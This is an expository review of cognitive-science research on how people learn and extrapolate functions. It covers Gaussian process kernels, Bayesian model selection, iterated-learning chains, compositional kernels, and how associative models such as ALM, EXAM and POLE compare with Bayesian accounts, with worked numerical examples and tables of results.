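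One can also go from a kernel to a regression. A result known as Mercer's theorem lets us write a kernel as a sum Σⱼ λⱼφⱼ(x)φⱼ(x′), possibly with infinitely many terms, and λⱼ then serves as the prior variance of the weight on φⱼ. For the smooth kernel with ℓ = 1 we can find a suitable sum by hand:

exp(−(x − x′)²/2) = exp(−x²/2) exp(−x′²/2) exp(xx′)

The last factor, exp(xx′), equals the sum of (xx′)ʲ/j! over all integers j ≥ 0. The basis functions are therefore xʲ exp(−x²/2)/√(j!), and each has a weight with prior variance 1. A learner who seems to rely only on how close inputs are to each other makes the same predictions as one who fits a weighted sum of these infinitely many functions.

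Griffiths and colleagues concluded in 2008 that learning rules and using similarity are two views of the same solution. This is a theorem for exact Bayesian learners with Gaussian priors, so predictions alone can't show whether such a learner is learning rules or using similarity.

It settles less of the psychologists' dispute than it might seem to, though. Under the linear kernel, the "similarity" of 10 to 2 is 21, while that of 2 to itself is only 5. Associative theorists meant closeness, which corresponds to kernels like the smooth one. ALM is also not exactly a Gaussian process. It divides by the total activation, so after (1, 1) and (2, 2) it would predict about 2 at an input of 10, where the smooth kernel gives 0. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledged in 2008 that there was no direct formal correspondence with ALM. The 2015 paper makes the stronger claim that ALM approximates a kind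 of smooth curve-fitting which a Gaussian process can represent.

The two views also differ in what a learner must remember and compute. The line-fitter can forget the examples and keep only its estimates of b₀ and b₁ and its uncertainty about them. The kernel user has to keep every example and invert a matrix that grows with their number. A psychologist could look for this difference in what people remember or how long they take. Which kernel best describes people's predictions is still an open question.

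### Choosing between kernels

A learner who is unsure which kernel is right can treat the kernel as one more unknown. The odds between two kernels after seeing the data are the prior odds times the ratio of their marginal likelihoods. For a Gaussian process, the marginal likelihood has an exact formula:

log p(**y**) = −½ **y**ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹**y** − ½ log |K + σ²I| − (n/2) log 2π

The first term measures how well the outputs fit the pattern of covariances. The second contains a determinant, which measures how widely the prior spreads its probability over possible outputs. Wilson and colleagues describe these as the terms for fit and complexity. For the examples (1, 1) and (2, 2) they come out as follows:

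| | Linear kernel | Smooth kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Fit term | −0.50 | −2.04 |
| Complexity term | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| Constant | −1.84 | −1.84 |
| Marginal likelihood | 0.0965 | 0.0261 |

The data are about 3.7 times as likely under the linear kernel as under the other. With equal prior odds, the linear kernel's posterior probability is 0.79, and the average prediction at 10 is 0.79 × 10 + 0.21 × 0, or about 7.9.

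This learner gives a probability of 0.79 to an output of exactly 10 and puts nearly all the rest between −3 and 3, so no one who shared these beliefs would expect an output near 7.9. If the penalty for an error is proportional to its size, the best answer is 10. An average of 7.9 over a group of people could hide a similar split, as with the averages in DeLosh's experiment.

*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to see where such a ratio comes from. The marginal likelihood is the product of the probabilities (densities, for continuous outputs) that the model gives to each example, given the ones before it. The smooth kernel gives the first output a slightly higher density than the linear kernel does, 0.242 against 0.220. For the second output, the linear kernel then predicts 1.5 ± 0.71 and the smooth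 kernel predicts 0.61 ± 0.80. The actual output is 2, which has a density of 0.439 under the linear kernel and 0.108 under the smooth one.

So far the smooth kernel has incurred no penalty for flexibility, and its complexity term is slightly better than the linear kernel's. The linear kernel could have fitted any pair of outputs, because two points always lie on some line. It leads only because it assigned a higher probability to larger outputs at larger inputs.

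The penalty appears with a third example. Suppose the outputs contain errors with a variance of 0.01, which changes the odds for the linear kernel after two examples only slightly, to 3.6 to 1. At an input of 3, the linear kernel predicts an output of 2.97 ± 0.24 and the smooth kernel predicts 1.27 ± 0.75. An output of 3 would raise the odds for the linear kernel to about 156 to 1, while an output of 1 would make the odds about 37 trillion to 1 for the smooth kernel.

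As with the "constant" and "anything goes" models, the more restrictive kernel spreads its probability over fewer outputs. The linear kernel concentrates it near 3, so it gains a lot when the output is there and loses enormously when it isn't. Murray and Ghahramani (2005), in *A note on the evidence and Bayesian Occam's razor*, explain the penalty on complex models in the same way. Occam's razor, the maxim of preferring the simpler of two explanations that fit, follows here from probability theory even if the learner starts with no preference for simplicity. *It's all in your head* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning arguments, traces the idea through work by Jefferys and Berger and by MacKay in the early 1990s and treats it as well established.

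Lotfi and colleagues retell Jefferys and Berger's example from astronomy. Irregularities in Mercury's orbit could have come from an undiscovered planet, from debris, or from a change to Newton's law of gravity. General relativity also fitted the orbit, and it has a much higher marginal likelihood than its rivals because it could not have fitted other orbits.

### What the razor penalises

A model can have many parameters without being flexible. The marginal likelihood penalizes priors that favour complicated functions, however many parameters produce them. Rasmussen and Ghahramani's *Occam's Razor* shows this by fitting sums of waves to 24 noisy points from a step function. When every frequency had the same prior variance, adding higher frequencies made typical functions rougher, and the marginal likelihood peaked at about six frequencies. When the prior variance shrank with the cube of the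 frequency, the marginal likelihood levelled off instead, and extra frequencies barely changed the predictions.

Murray and Ghahramani consider a model of nine yes-or-no observations that gives each of the 512 possible outcomes a probability of 1/512. This is a larger version of the "anything goes" model from the 16-function example. It has no adjustable parameters, yet it gives orderly data a lower probability than models with one, two or three parameters do. Murray and Ghahramani conclude that "parameter counting has no real meaning".

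One weakness of the razor is that it cannot rule out a prior built to fit data already seen. Such a prior can put almost all its probability on those data. It will then score higher than any prior chosen without seeing them, but predict new cases badly.

The marginal likelihood measures how well the prior predicted the data, which can differ from how well the learner will predict from now on. Lotfi and colleagues make this argument in general terms, and the two exact examples illustrate it. If the intercept and slope have a prior standard deviation of 100 instead of 1, the linear model's prediction at 10 is still exactly 10, since only one line passes through the points. But the prior now spreads over a far larger range of outputs, so the marginal likelihood falls by a factor of about 6,000. The smooth kernel is then favored by about 1,600 to 1, and the averaged prediction at 10 drops from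 7.9 to 0.006, even though the examples and the set of lines the learner considers possible are unchanged. A Bayesian account of people is therefore incomplete until it specifies the prior in detail.

### The Griffiths and Lucas models

Griffiths and colleagues proposed that people's prior mixes four kinds of function. Two are straight lines. Increasing lines have a prior mean of 0 for the intercept and 1 for the slope, and decreasing lines have prior means of 1 and −1. Inputs and outputs run from 0 to 1, so a typical line of either kind crosses the whole range. The other two kinds are quadratics and functions that are probable under a smooth kernel. The 2015 version kept these four kinds but changed their weights.

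| Kind of function | Prior in 2008 | Ratio in 2015 | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing line | 50% | 8 | 87.8% |
| Decreasing line | 40% | 1 | 11.0% |
| Quadratic | 9% | 0.1 | 1.1% |
| Smooth | 1% | 0.01 | 0.1% |

The 8 to 1 ratio comes from an experiment by Kalish and colleagues in which each person learned from the previous person's answers, and increasing lines emerged about eight times as often as decreasing ones. For the other weights, Lucas and colleagues had evidence only for their order, based largely on Brehmer's finding about which relationships come to mind first, and they chose the tenfold steps themselves. They did not tune the weights to the results they wanted to explain, but they did use the order of difficulty that people show when learning functions. Reproducing that order was one of the model's tests, so some of its success on that test came from how the weights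 were chosen.

This prior strongly favors increasing lines but still allows many other functions. An increasing line starts out 800 times as probable as a smooth curve, but in the three-point example, a single output well off the line shifted the odds by a factor of far more than 800. To make predictions, the researchers' program repeatedly draws a kind of function, with probability proportional to its prior weight times its marginal likelihood, and then adjusts the settings of the corresponding kernel. Lucas and colleagues do not suggest that people make predictions this way.

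Ideally, a rational analysis would take its prior from the learner's environment, but Lucas and colleagues admit that they cannot show that lines are as common as their prior weights imply. To count the functions in the environment, they would need to know which pairs of quantities people notice over long periods. They do offer reasons to think lines are common. For example, many everyday physical relationships are linear, and objects of similar shape have heights roughly proportional to their widths. These reasons are plausible, but they come nowhere near establishing a ratio of 800 to 1. The model explains how people's answers could follow from a prior, but does much less to explain why they should have that prior. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) uses language models as a source of priors instead.

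The model's designers acknowledge that it has gaps. It has no kernel for repeating patterns, although people can learn them with difficulty, and it assumes perfect memory for the examples. Because an exact posterior is the same whatever order the examples come in, the model also cannot explain why people learn better when inputs arrive in increasing order. ALM can explain this effect.

Schulz fills the first gap with a periodic kernel and lets kernels combine. Adding two kernels gives the prior for a sum of two independent functions, such as a steady rise with a wave on top. Adding kernels differs from being unsure which one is right. For the examples (1, 1) and (2, 2), adding the linear and smooth kernels gives a prediction of 7.4 ± 5.0 at an input of 10. The mean is close to the earlier 7.9, but the distribution now has a single broad peak at 7.4.

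### Data that mix several relations

All the models so far assume that a single function produced the data, which is often false. In some hybrid cars, the same pressure on the accelerator has different effects depending on whether the combustion engine is running, and a driver who can't tell whether it is will see two relationships at once. Kalish and colleagues found in 2004 that people can learn such mixtures. In one of their experiments, the examples lay on two parallel line segments with a gap between them, and many people's answers in the gap fell on both lines.

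Both relationships are real here, and more data will only confirm that there are two. A learner who is unsure between a linear and a smooth kernel does not capture this, because that learner still believes in one true function and can usually find out which kind it is with more data.

Lucas and colleagues therefore extended the model so that each example belongs to one of an unknown number of relations, each with its own Gaussian process. Before the learner considers a new example's output, the probability that the example belongs to an existing relation is proportional to the number of examples already in it, and the probability that it starts a new relation is proportional to a constant, α. Statisticians call this prior a Chinese restaurant process, after customers who tend to join fuller tables. Suppose six examples belong to one line and three to another. With α = 1, the next example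 has a 60% chance of belonging to the larger group, 30% to the smaller and a 10% chance of starting a third. With α = 10, these chances are 32%, 16% and 53%. The learner then considers the output and updates the probabilities according to how well each relation predicts it.

In this version, an example's input does not affect its prior probability of being assigned to a given relation. Another version, a mixture of experts, gives each relation its own typical range of inputs, so examples with similar inputs tend to come from the same relation. It can then use one line at low inputs and another at high inputs, and still split its predictions between two answers where the ranges meet.

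The extra flexibility came with some extra fitting. Lucas and colleagues set α to 1 for the standard experiments and to 10 for those with mixed relations, and assumed one-tenth of the error variance in the latter. Participants cannot know in advance which kind of experiment they will face, so a full account would have to explain how people arrive at the right settings or manage with the same settings for both.

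## What people expect of an unknown function

Griffiths, Lucas and their colleagues set much of their model's prior by hand, guided by which relationships people learn easily. Psychologists have also tried to measure people's prior in experiments. This is hard because an experimenter sees only a person's answers, which also depend on the examples the person saw and how much they remember of them. Psychologists have tried three main methods: passing answers from person to person until the original examples no longer affect them, inferring a kernel from the curves people draw, and having people choose between the extrapolations of competing kernels.

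### Passing answers down a chain

In iterated learning, each learner's answers become the next learner's training examples. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Iterated Learning*, the method goes back to Bartlett's work on memory, and researchers have also used it to study how miniature languages and birdsong evolve.

Suppose every learner has the same prior P(h) over hypotheses. Each one receives data d, picks a hypothesis at random according to its posterior probability, and uses it to produce data for the next learner. Now suppose that at some point in the chain, the probability that a learner holds h is exactly P(h). That learner produces data d with probability P(d), and the next learner picks h with probability

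Σ P(h | d) P(d) = Σ P(d | h) P(h) = P(h)

where the sums run over all possible data d. The first equality is Bayes' rule, and the second holds because the probabilities of all possible data under h add up to one. Once the hypotheses in the chain follow the prior, they therefore keep following it. Under fairly general conditions, the chain also reaches this state from any starting data.

A small example shows how quickly this can happen. Every learner chooses between two hypotheses, "rising" and "falling", and gives "rising" a prior of 0.8. Each learner passes on one example, which matches the hypothesis that learner picked nine times in ten. The posterior for "rising" is 0.97 after a rising example and 0.31 after a falling one. If the first teacher holds "falling", the first four learners pick "rising" with probabilities 0.37, 0.57, 0.68 and 0.74, and the ninth with probability 0.80.

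In 2007, Kalish and colleagues ran 32 such chains of nine students each. For each of 50 bars of different lengths, a student guessed the length of a second bar and then saw the correct length. The student then completed 50 more trials without feedback, half of them with new bars. Without the students' knowledge, these answers became the next student's training examples. Eight chains started from each of four relations: the rising line y = x, the falling line y = 101 − x, a U-shaped curve, and random pairings.

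Within a few generations, 28 of the 32 chains had settled on a rising line. Three ended on a falling line, and one had not settled by the ninth student. Lucas and colleagues describe the typical end point as a line with a slope of one and an intercept of zero. They also found that students in the middle of the chains often preserved a falling line when they received one, which suggests that people find such lines fairly plausible. Some students treated scattered points as a falling line laid over a rising one.

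How accurately these results reveal people's priors depends on whether people choose hypotheses at random, in proportion to their posterior probability. In the example above, a learner who always picked the more probable hypothesis would follow the direction of the example received, and the chain would spend half its time on each hypothesis for any prior probability of "rising" between 0.1 and 0.9. With a prior above 0.9, every learner would pick "rising" regardless of the data. Such a chain could therefore understate or overstate the bias. This matters for the 2015 model because its 8 to 1 ratio of rising to falling lines comes from these chains, very few of which ended on falling lines.

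The argument also depends on all learners having the same prior. Navarro, Perfors and colleagues (2018) point out in *When Extremists Win* that this assumption is often unreasonable. Suppose half the learners in the example give "rising" a prior of 0.5, the other half give it 0.99, and their order in the chain is random. The average prior is about 0.75, but the chain settles at about 0.85 because confident learners change their minds less and so have more influence on what reaches the next learner.

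In the preprint *Learning from oneself*, about 1,800 people learned over several rounds from their own earlier predictions. In the last round, their answers still reflected the function they had started with. This seems different from the chains, where even random points usually became a rising line. Memory could explain the difference, because the convergence argument assumes that each learner starts from the prior, and someone who remembers the previous round does not.

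### Working back from people's curves

In *The Human Kernel*, Wilson and colleagues also assumed that people's answers are random draws from their posteriors, but used the draws differently. One person's curve reveals little about the kernel behind it. Many people's curves show which outputs tend to be high or low together, and this is what a kernel describes. If M people extend the same curve, an estimate of the covariance between the outputs at x and x′ is

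(1/M) Σ fᵢ(x) fᵢ(x′) − f̄(x) f̄(x′)

where fᵢ is person i's curve and f̄ is the average curve. Earlier studies mostly analysed only the average, which discards this information.

For some problems, the researchers instead searched for the kernel that made people's extrapolations most probable, given the data those people had seen. They searched among spectral mixture kernels, which are sums of terms of the form w exp(−2π²vτ²) cos(2πμτ), where τ is the distance between two inputs. Each term is a wave that fades as τ grows. With enough terms, the sum can approximate any kernel that depends only on τ.

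They first tried this on a simulated learner that received data generated from one kernel and made predictions with another. From a single predicted curve, the method recovered only the rapid variation in the learner's kernel. With more curves, it also recovered the slow variation, and it converged on the learner's kernel rather than the one that generated the data, as a method for measuring human biases must.

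Twenty people then extended five curves, followed by the first curve again. The curves came from a rational quadratic kernel, under which correlations fade slowly with distance. One such kernel, 1/(1 + τ²/2), gives a correlation of 0.18 at a distance of 3, where the smooth kernel with ℓ = 1 gives 0.01. At first, people's answers already implied long-range correlations but varied widely. When people saw the first curve again, they were more confident and judged its overall scale better. They still overestimated the long-range correlations, perhaps because of a strong prior expectation. Ten other participants extended a second set of curves, which had linear trends. They seemed to learn to expect such trends, and their answers became more alike.

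People's expectations can change within a single session. Li, Callaway and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Learning to Learn Functions* by having two groups practise on ten functions each. In one experiment, the functions had the same shapes in both groups, but one group's functions sat higher on the graph. The groups then made systematically different predictions from identical test data. Such an experiment measures a person's prior at that moment, which may differ from the one they arrived with.

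Wilson and colleagues also gave 40 people a sawtooth and a step function, whose sudden jumps standard kernels handle badly. The researchers sorted the sawtooth answers into three clusters, one of which continued the teeth reasonably. The predictions of a spectral mixture kernel fitted to the same data soon returned to the prior mean. For the step function, they separated out the answers that took between 50 and 200 seconds and varied by no more than 3 units, and judged these reasonable. The spectral mixture kernel captured some of the steps, but its predictions were overconfident, and the smooth kernel captured little structure.

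These results show that some people extend patterns that standard kernels miss, but they are weaker evidence that the researchers found the kernel people use. A curve drawn from the estimated covariance is a weighted mix of the curves participants drew, so it will resemble theirs however they produced them. A stricter test would use the kernel to predict answers to a new problem. For the step function, the researchers also selected answers for the estimate based partly on what they considered reasonable.

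Treating different people's curves as draws from one posterior can also mistake disagreement between people for uncertainty within each person. Suppose half the participants are certain that the output rises by 1 per unit of input, and the other half are certain that it falls by 1. The covariance across people is then xx′, the same as if everyone were unsure and picked a slope at random from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that people have different biases, but say they were more interested in what people share.

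Asking the same person more than once is one way to tell disagreement from uncertainty. In *Simplicity Bias in the Estimation of Causal Functions*, Little and Shiffrin (2009) showed five graduate students 108 plots of noisy data, with each function appearing three times. The students marked points on what they took to be the true curve, and the researchers estimated each student's prior over polynomials of different degrees. Three students leaned most towards sloping lines and two towards flat ones. The degree of a student's curve changed between repetitions in only 6% to 17% of cases. These biases seem to be stable individual differences, though the sample is very small.

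### Which curve looks right

Wilson and colleagues used a ranking task to compare people's preference for simplicity with the marginal likelihood's penalty on complexity. They generated data from a smooth kernel, showed people five points, and asked them to rank seven curves through those points. One curve used the length-scale with the highest marginal likelihood, one was the function that had generated the data, and the other five had length-scales from long to short, so they ranged from simple to wiggly. Fifty people ranked the curves for each of four data sets.

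The curve with the highest marginal likelihood received 37% of first places, compared with 14% expected by chance. The true function and the two simpler curves received between 15% and 18% each, and the three wiggliest received the rest. Both people's rankings and the marginal likelihood fell as curves became wigglier than the best fit. But overly simple curves did worse by marginal likelihood than in people's rankings, and one of them had the lowest marginal likelihood of the seven.

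This preference for simplicity is stronger than it first appears, because Wilson and colleagues show that choosing a length-scale by marginal likelihood already tends to give curves that are too smooth. But when choosing trend lines for scatter plots, people have also favoured curves more complex than the ones that would predict best. All the curves in the ranking task came from one family of smooth functions, so the task could show how smooth people expect a function to be but not whether they would have preferred a zigzag.

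### Functions made of parts

The number of airline passengers rises over the years and goes up and down within each year. The sum of a line and a wave describes this pattern, though neither does alone. In *Probing the Compositionality of Intuitive Functions* (2016), Schulz, Tenenbaum and colleagues proposed that people understand complicated functions by breaking them into simple parts like these.

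Their grammar has three basic kernels: linear, smooth and periodic. It can add or multiply them, using each at most once, which gives 14 possibilities. The sum of the linear and periodic kernels suits data like the airline figures, while their product gives a wave whose height changes steadily along the input. Multiplying the periodic and smooth kernels gives a pattern that repeats but slowly changes shape. For example, if the smooth kernel's length-scale is two periods, the correlation between outputs is 0.88 when they are one period apart and 0.14 when they are four periods apart.

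The researchers compared this grammar with the smooth kernel alone and with the spectral mixture kernel, which is flexible but has no separate parts for lines and repetition. In one test, 52 people saw 20 functions generated from the grammar and chose the best continuation of each. In another, 65 people did the same for functions generated from a spectral mixture. In a third, 36 people drew curves through clouds of points, including regions where points were missing, and the researchers measured how far each kernel's prediction was from the drawings.

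| | Grammar | Spectral mixture | Smooth kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices, when the grammar generated the function | 69% | 17% | 14% |
| Choices, when a spectral mixture generated it | 68% | 32% | not offered |
| Distance from drawings, interpolation | 58.3 | 87.0 | 55.8 |
| Distance from drawings, extrapolation | 83.9 | 110.5 | 97.9 |

The second row is the most informative because people preferred the grammar's continuation even though the function came from the competing model. In the first row, people who chose the grammar's continuation might just have recognised the correct pattern. In the drawing test, the smooth kernel did about as well as the grammar inside the range of the data but worse outside it.

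In a further experiment, 51 people repeatedly chose between the continuation they had last accepted and a new one picked at random from the grammar's 14 possibilities. If people choose each option with a probability proportional to how likely they think it is, then in the long run they will accept each one in that same proportion. After about 30 choices per function, people's preferences closely matched the kernels that had generated the data, and correlated at 0.91 with a score based on marginal likelihood. With four unlabelled real data sets, including airline passengers and searches for the band Wham!, the correlation was 0.83. This method can show which of the grammar's combinations people prefer, but it cannot test the grammar itself, because every option came from it.

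Schulz and colleagues also have some evidence that people don't prefer compositional continuations just because spectral mixture continuations often fade into a flat line. They showed 50 people points from 40 functions, half from the compositional grammar and half from the spectral mixture, with similar spectral entropy and other measures of complexity. People judged the compositional functions to be more predictable, and the gap widened as they saw more points. Fading could not explain the difference because no continuations were shown. In 2017 the same group again found a preference for compositional functions when the alternatives had similar low-level visual properties.

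### Remembering the points or seeing them

The chains suggest that people strongly expect a rising line, but in experiments using the other two methods, people readily extended waves and sawtooth patterns. Students in the chains saw one pair of bars at a time and had to remember the earlier ones, whereas people in the other experiments saw all the points on a graph.

In *Data Availability and Function Extrapolation*, León Villagrá, Preda and Lucas (2018) tested whether memory explains the difference. They gave 322 people 40 training examples of a line, a quadratic or a wave, followed by 40 extrapolation trials. One group saw bars, as in the older experiments. A second group saw points that stayed visible on a graph, and a third saw points that vanished after each trial. Vanishing points should work about as well as permanent ones if the graph format encourages richer extrapolation, but about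 as badly as bars if memory explains the difference.

The average error was 0.10 with points that stayed visible and 0.19 with either points that disappeared or bars. Once the analysis accounted for whether people could still see the data, the choice between bars and a graph had no reliable effect.

The line, y = 0.7x + 0.2, was deliberately shallower than y = x. People who had to rely on memory tended to drift towards y = x, whether they saw bars or a graph. In the iterated-learning chains, a student could have produced something close to y = x just by copying the length of the first bar. The drift with graphs eases that worry, because points on a graph give people no bar to copy.

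To see whether one prior could explain all three formats, León Villagrá and colleagues used a prior much like that of the 2015 model, with a small weight added for periodic functions. They gave the model all 40 examples to represent people who could see the data, and only the last five to represent people who could not. A learner with fewer examples leans more on its prior, so this should produce more rising lines. The idea worked only in part:

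- For the line, the model assigned about 60% of people to the right group, which is only slightly better than guessing.
- For the quadratic, it predicted nearly straight continuations even with all the data, while people who could see the points drew steeper curves.
- For the wave, it predicted rising lines from five examples. Many people who could no longer see the data drew waves anyway, and the model wrongly classed 78% of them as having all the data.

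Forgetting explains much of the difference in error, but the model is probably wrong about what people forget. León Villagrá and colleagues suggest that people may remember that a function goes up and down better than they remember its exact values. The prior may also give too little weight to wave-like functions.

Noise, like forgetting, can lead people to favour simple curves. The students in Little and Shiffrin's study saw all the data at once and still favoured simple curves, but the data were noisy, and a Bayesian analysis of the same data also favoured simple curves in many cases. Wilson and colleagues used noise-free data, in which a wiggle is more likely to be part of the function.

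People may also assume there is no noise when they haven't been told whether there is any. In *Generalizing Functions in Sparse Domains* (León-Villagrá and Lucas, 2019), 50 people with no training saw three points at heights of 0.475, 0.525 and 0.5, and chose one of six continuations. Of their choices, 58% were waves and 10% were straight lines. No straight line passes exactly through those points, so choosing one means accepting some error. After training on rising lines, 44% of people chose the matching line, and after training on falling lines, 53% did.

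### From a line of examples to a whole plane

Memory demands do not always make people revert to straight lines. In *Superspace extrapolation reveals inductive biases in function learning*, Lucas, Sterling and Kemp (2012) showed 33 people two bars at a time and asked them to predict the length of a third. The lengths of the two bars, x and y, define a point on a plane. All 40 training examples lay along one line in that plane, but the test trials covered the whole plane.

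Data like these do not determine the answer. For example, if the lengths of the two bars, x and y, add up to 1 in every training example, the difference between them, |x − y|, always equals |2x − 1|. The examples then fit both a rule that uses both bars and a rule that uses only the first. When both bars are 0.9 long, the two-bar rule gives 0 and the one-bar rule gives 0.8.

Each participant tried five functions, either in their original form or rotated by a quarter turn about the centre of the plane. Rotation turns |x − y| into |x + y − 1|, for example. Rotation preserves the distances between points, so a learner who relied only on those distances should do equally well on both versions.

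| Original function | Average error, original | Average error, rotated |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.039 | 0.055 |
| (x + y)/2 | 0.071 | 0.151 |
| xy | 0.092 | 0.140 |
| \|x − y\| | 0.123 | 0.247 |
| the larger of x and y | 0.046 | 0.130 |

For all five original functions, the true function fitted most participants' answers better than any alternative the researchers tried. Many people could describe the rule, for instance as "the larger of the two values". Rotation made every function harder except x, which became 1 − y, a rule participants could learn by watching the empty part of the second bar. Participants therefore seem to expect rules that directly relate the lengths of the bars, including some nonlinear ones.

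Lucas and colleagues reproduced most of these answers by adding kernels for the product, the difference and the maximum to the 2008 prior, each with a tenth of the weight of the smooth kernel. The model failed most clearly on the rotated difference, where its answers were more extreme than people's. It could multiply the difference by any number to fit the examples, which people perhaps cannot do. The researchers picked the three extra kernels to match the functions in their experiment, so the good fit is little evidence of which other rules people would find natural.

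## Which experiments separate the associative and Bayesian accounts

The associative and Bayesian accounts of function learning are hard to test against each other because they overlap. As Lucas and colleagues point out, ALM, the associative network that links inputs to outputs, comes close to fitting a cubic spline. This is a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, and the usual way to fit one is to choose the function f that minimises

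Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λ ∫ f″(x)² dx

The sum measures the error on the examples, the integral measures how much the curve bends, and λ sets how much bending counts. The average prediction of a Gaussian process with a suitable kernel is the same curve, so an associative learner and a Bayesian learner can fill the gaps between examples in much the same way. Outside the range of the examples, the best spline continues in a straight line, because a straight line doesn't bend, whereas ALM levels off. EXAM, which adds a straight-line response rule to ALM, also continues in a straight line.

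ALM and EXAM also describe the steps a learner takes, whereas the Gaussian process models describe a good solution. If people reach that solution by something like EXAM, both models should fit, and EXAM might fit better because it would capture quirks that come from the steps. A slightly better fit by either model is therefore weak evidence for choosing between them. Behavior that one model cannot produce at any parameter setting is more informative.

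### Difficulty and extrapolation

One common test is whether the functions that are hard for people are also hard for a model. In one of Byun's experiments, people's average error was 0.18 on a straight line, 0.28 on a quadratic and 0.68 on a cyclic function, which repeatedly rises and falls. McDaniel and Busemeyer had collected 13 such results from four experiments, and Lucas and colleagues added their own models to the comparison. Their plain mixture model uses the prior over four kinds of function, and their mixture of experts also allows different examples to follow different relations.

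| Correlation between human and model errors | ALM | Plain mixture | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 results | .83 | .89 | .93 |
| All 13 results, by rank | .55 | .74 | .79 |
| Average within each experiment | .99 | .96 | .97 |

ALM gets the order of difficulty right within an experiment but does worse when results from different experiments are pooled. The within-experiment correlations are a weak test, because each experiment had only two to five functions, and with two functions a correlation can only be 1 or −1. The pooled correlations depend heavily on the cyclic function. Without it, the published errors give correlations of about .48 for ALM and .76 for the mixture of experts. That still favours the Gaussian process model. But a hybrid network that McDaniel and Busemeyer built from S-shaped curves also reached .93 on all 13 results, so the order of difficulty alone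 is not enough to choose between the models.

Extrapolation should separate the models better. Lucas and colleagues compared model predictions with students' average answers for inputs outside the training range, using data from the experiment by DeLosh and colleagues.

| Correlation with average human extrapolation | Straight line | Exponential | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXAM | .999 | .997 | .961 |
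| Gaussian process, lines only | .996 | .972 | .277 |
| Gaussian process, smooth kernel only | .996 | .989 | .921 |
| Plain mixture | .996 | .971 | .513 |
| Mixture of experts | .996 | .982 | .957 |

The correlations distinguish the models only on the quadratic, partly because correlation ignores scale. On the straight line, a model whose answers rose half as fast as people's would still have a correlation of 1, so these figures cannot show whether a model reproduces the students' tendency to answer too low there.

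On the quadratic, EXAM and the mixture of experts are practically tied. Lucas and colleagues note in their model's favour that EXAM's two parameters were adjusted separately for each function, whereas each Gaussian process model kept one setting for all the difficulty and extrapolation results. This advantage is real but smaller than it sounds, because they chose the mixture of experts' setting from 40 combinations by how well it matched human answers, including the extrapolation answers in the table. In the original experiment, DeLosh and colleagues had set EXAM's parameters from training trials alone.

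The plain mixture's .513 is also hard to explain, since its prior includes quadratics. Perhaps the mixture of experts does better because it can fit separate lines to the rising and falling halves of the curve and extend both. But Lucas and colleagues also set its error variance to a fifth of the plain mixture's, which may explain part of the improvement.

Other tasks favour different models. Narain, Smeets and colleagues (2014), in *Structure learning and the Occam's razor principle*, asked people to shoot at a target whose time of appearance depended on its position. They compared six participants' answers in regions without feedback with the predictions of simple stand-ins for ALM and POLE (an associative model described below), polynomials, and a Gaussian process with a smooth kernel. The polynomials that had generated the data predicted these answers best, and most participants could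 later pick the right curves from a sheet of 16 graphs. This is evidence against generalising by closeness alone, but not against the Bayesian account, because polynomials with Gaussian priors on their coefficients are also Gaussian processes.

In *Mapping Shape to Visuomotor Mapping*, by contrast, people learned where to point from how spiky a shape was, and nearly everyone's responses departed from a straight line. For shapes rounder than the training examples, they stayed close to the nearest trained answer, as ALM predicts. But a Bayesian model that generalises by similarity also predicted this well, so neither flat nor straight extrapolation is enough to tell associative learning from Bayesian learning.

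### Two answers to one input

Knowledge partitioning separates the two accounts more decisively. People sometimes hold separate, contradictory pieces of knowledge about the same task. Lewandowsky, Kalish and Ngang found in 2002 that people predicting how fast a fire would spread learned two different relationships, and used one for ordinary forest fires and the other for fires lit deliberately to hold back a blaze.

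Kalish, Lewandowsky and Kruschke's *Population of Linear Experts* (2004) reports an experiment in which people were trained on two parallel line segments with a gap between them. For inputs in the gap, many people gave some answers on one line and some on the other, which shows that people partition their knowledge even without such a label. As a small example, suppose the training points at inputs 10, 20, 30 and 40 lie on the line y = x, and those at 60, 70, 80 and 90 lie on y = x + 30. At an input of 50, the first line gives 50 and the second gives 80.

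EXAM cannot do this. At 50 it is equally likely to recall the example at 40 or the one at 60. If it recalls 40, it computes the slope from the neighbours at 30 and 60, which is (90 − 30)/30 = 2, and answers 40 + 10 × 2 = 60. If it recalls 60, the slope is again 2 and the answer is 70. Its average prediction is 65, and neither individual answer lies on a line that people use. A Gaussian process with a single kernel has a similar problem, because its prediction at any input is a normal distribution, which has only one peak.

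Kalish and colleagues proposed a network called POLE, for "population of linear experts", that can give both answers. It holds a stock of straight lines, and learning adjusts the links that determine which line to use for each input. In the example, learning strengthens the links from inputs up to 40 to the line y = x, and from inputs of 60 and above to y = x + 30. At 50 the two lines compete, so the network sometimes answers 50 and sometimes 80. POLE therefore makes the unusual prediction that one person, asked about the same input several times, should give answers that cluster around different values. Three experiments supported this prediction.

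The mixture of experts produces the same pattern by inference, splitting its probability at an input of 50 between the two lines. Lucas and colleagues tested this on answers from 12 of Kalish's participants, four from each experiment. Their single-relation model matched the overall trend in the experiment with a gap between the segments, but missed individuals' jumps from one line to the other. It also missed the double answers in the other two experiments, which the versions with several relations predicted. But the comparison pooled four people's answers at a time, so it is only a loose test of POLE's claim about individuals.

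Yang and Lewandowsky (2004) found a similar result for categories in *Knowledge partitioning in categorization*. Many people used a context cue to switch between partial strategies, although the cue did not predict the category. The category-learning network from which Busemeyer's group had developed ALM could not account for this.

These findings rule out EXAM as a complete account, but they do not single out the Bayesian one. POLE, an associative network that learns by adjusting links, can also give two answers because it contains several rules. An associative model might not even need rules to do this. *Competitive retrieval strategy causes multimodal response distributions in multiple-cue judgments* traces clustered answers in a related task to competition between memories. However, when people learned two segments with mirrored slopes, which should suit POLE, it fitted their training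 answers better than EXAM did but predicted their answers to new inputs less well.

### Waves and zigzags

Bott and Heit reported in 2004 that people can extrapolate a cyclic function nonlinearly. Such functions are hard to learn, as Byun's error of 0.68 shows, but some people do continue the wave. EXAM also cannot account for this, because it extrapolates along a single slope, so its predictions never reverse direction outside the training range.

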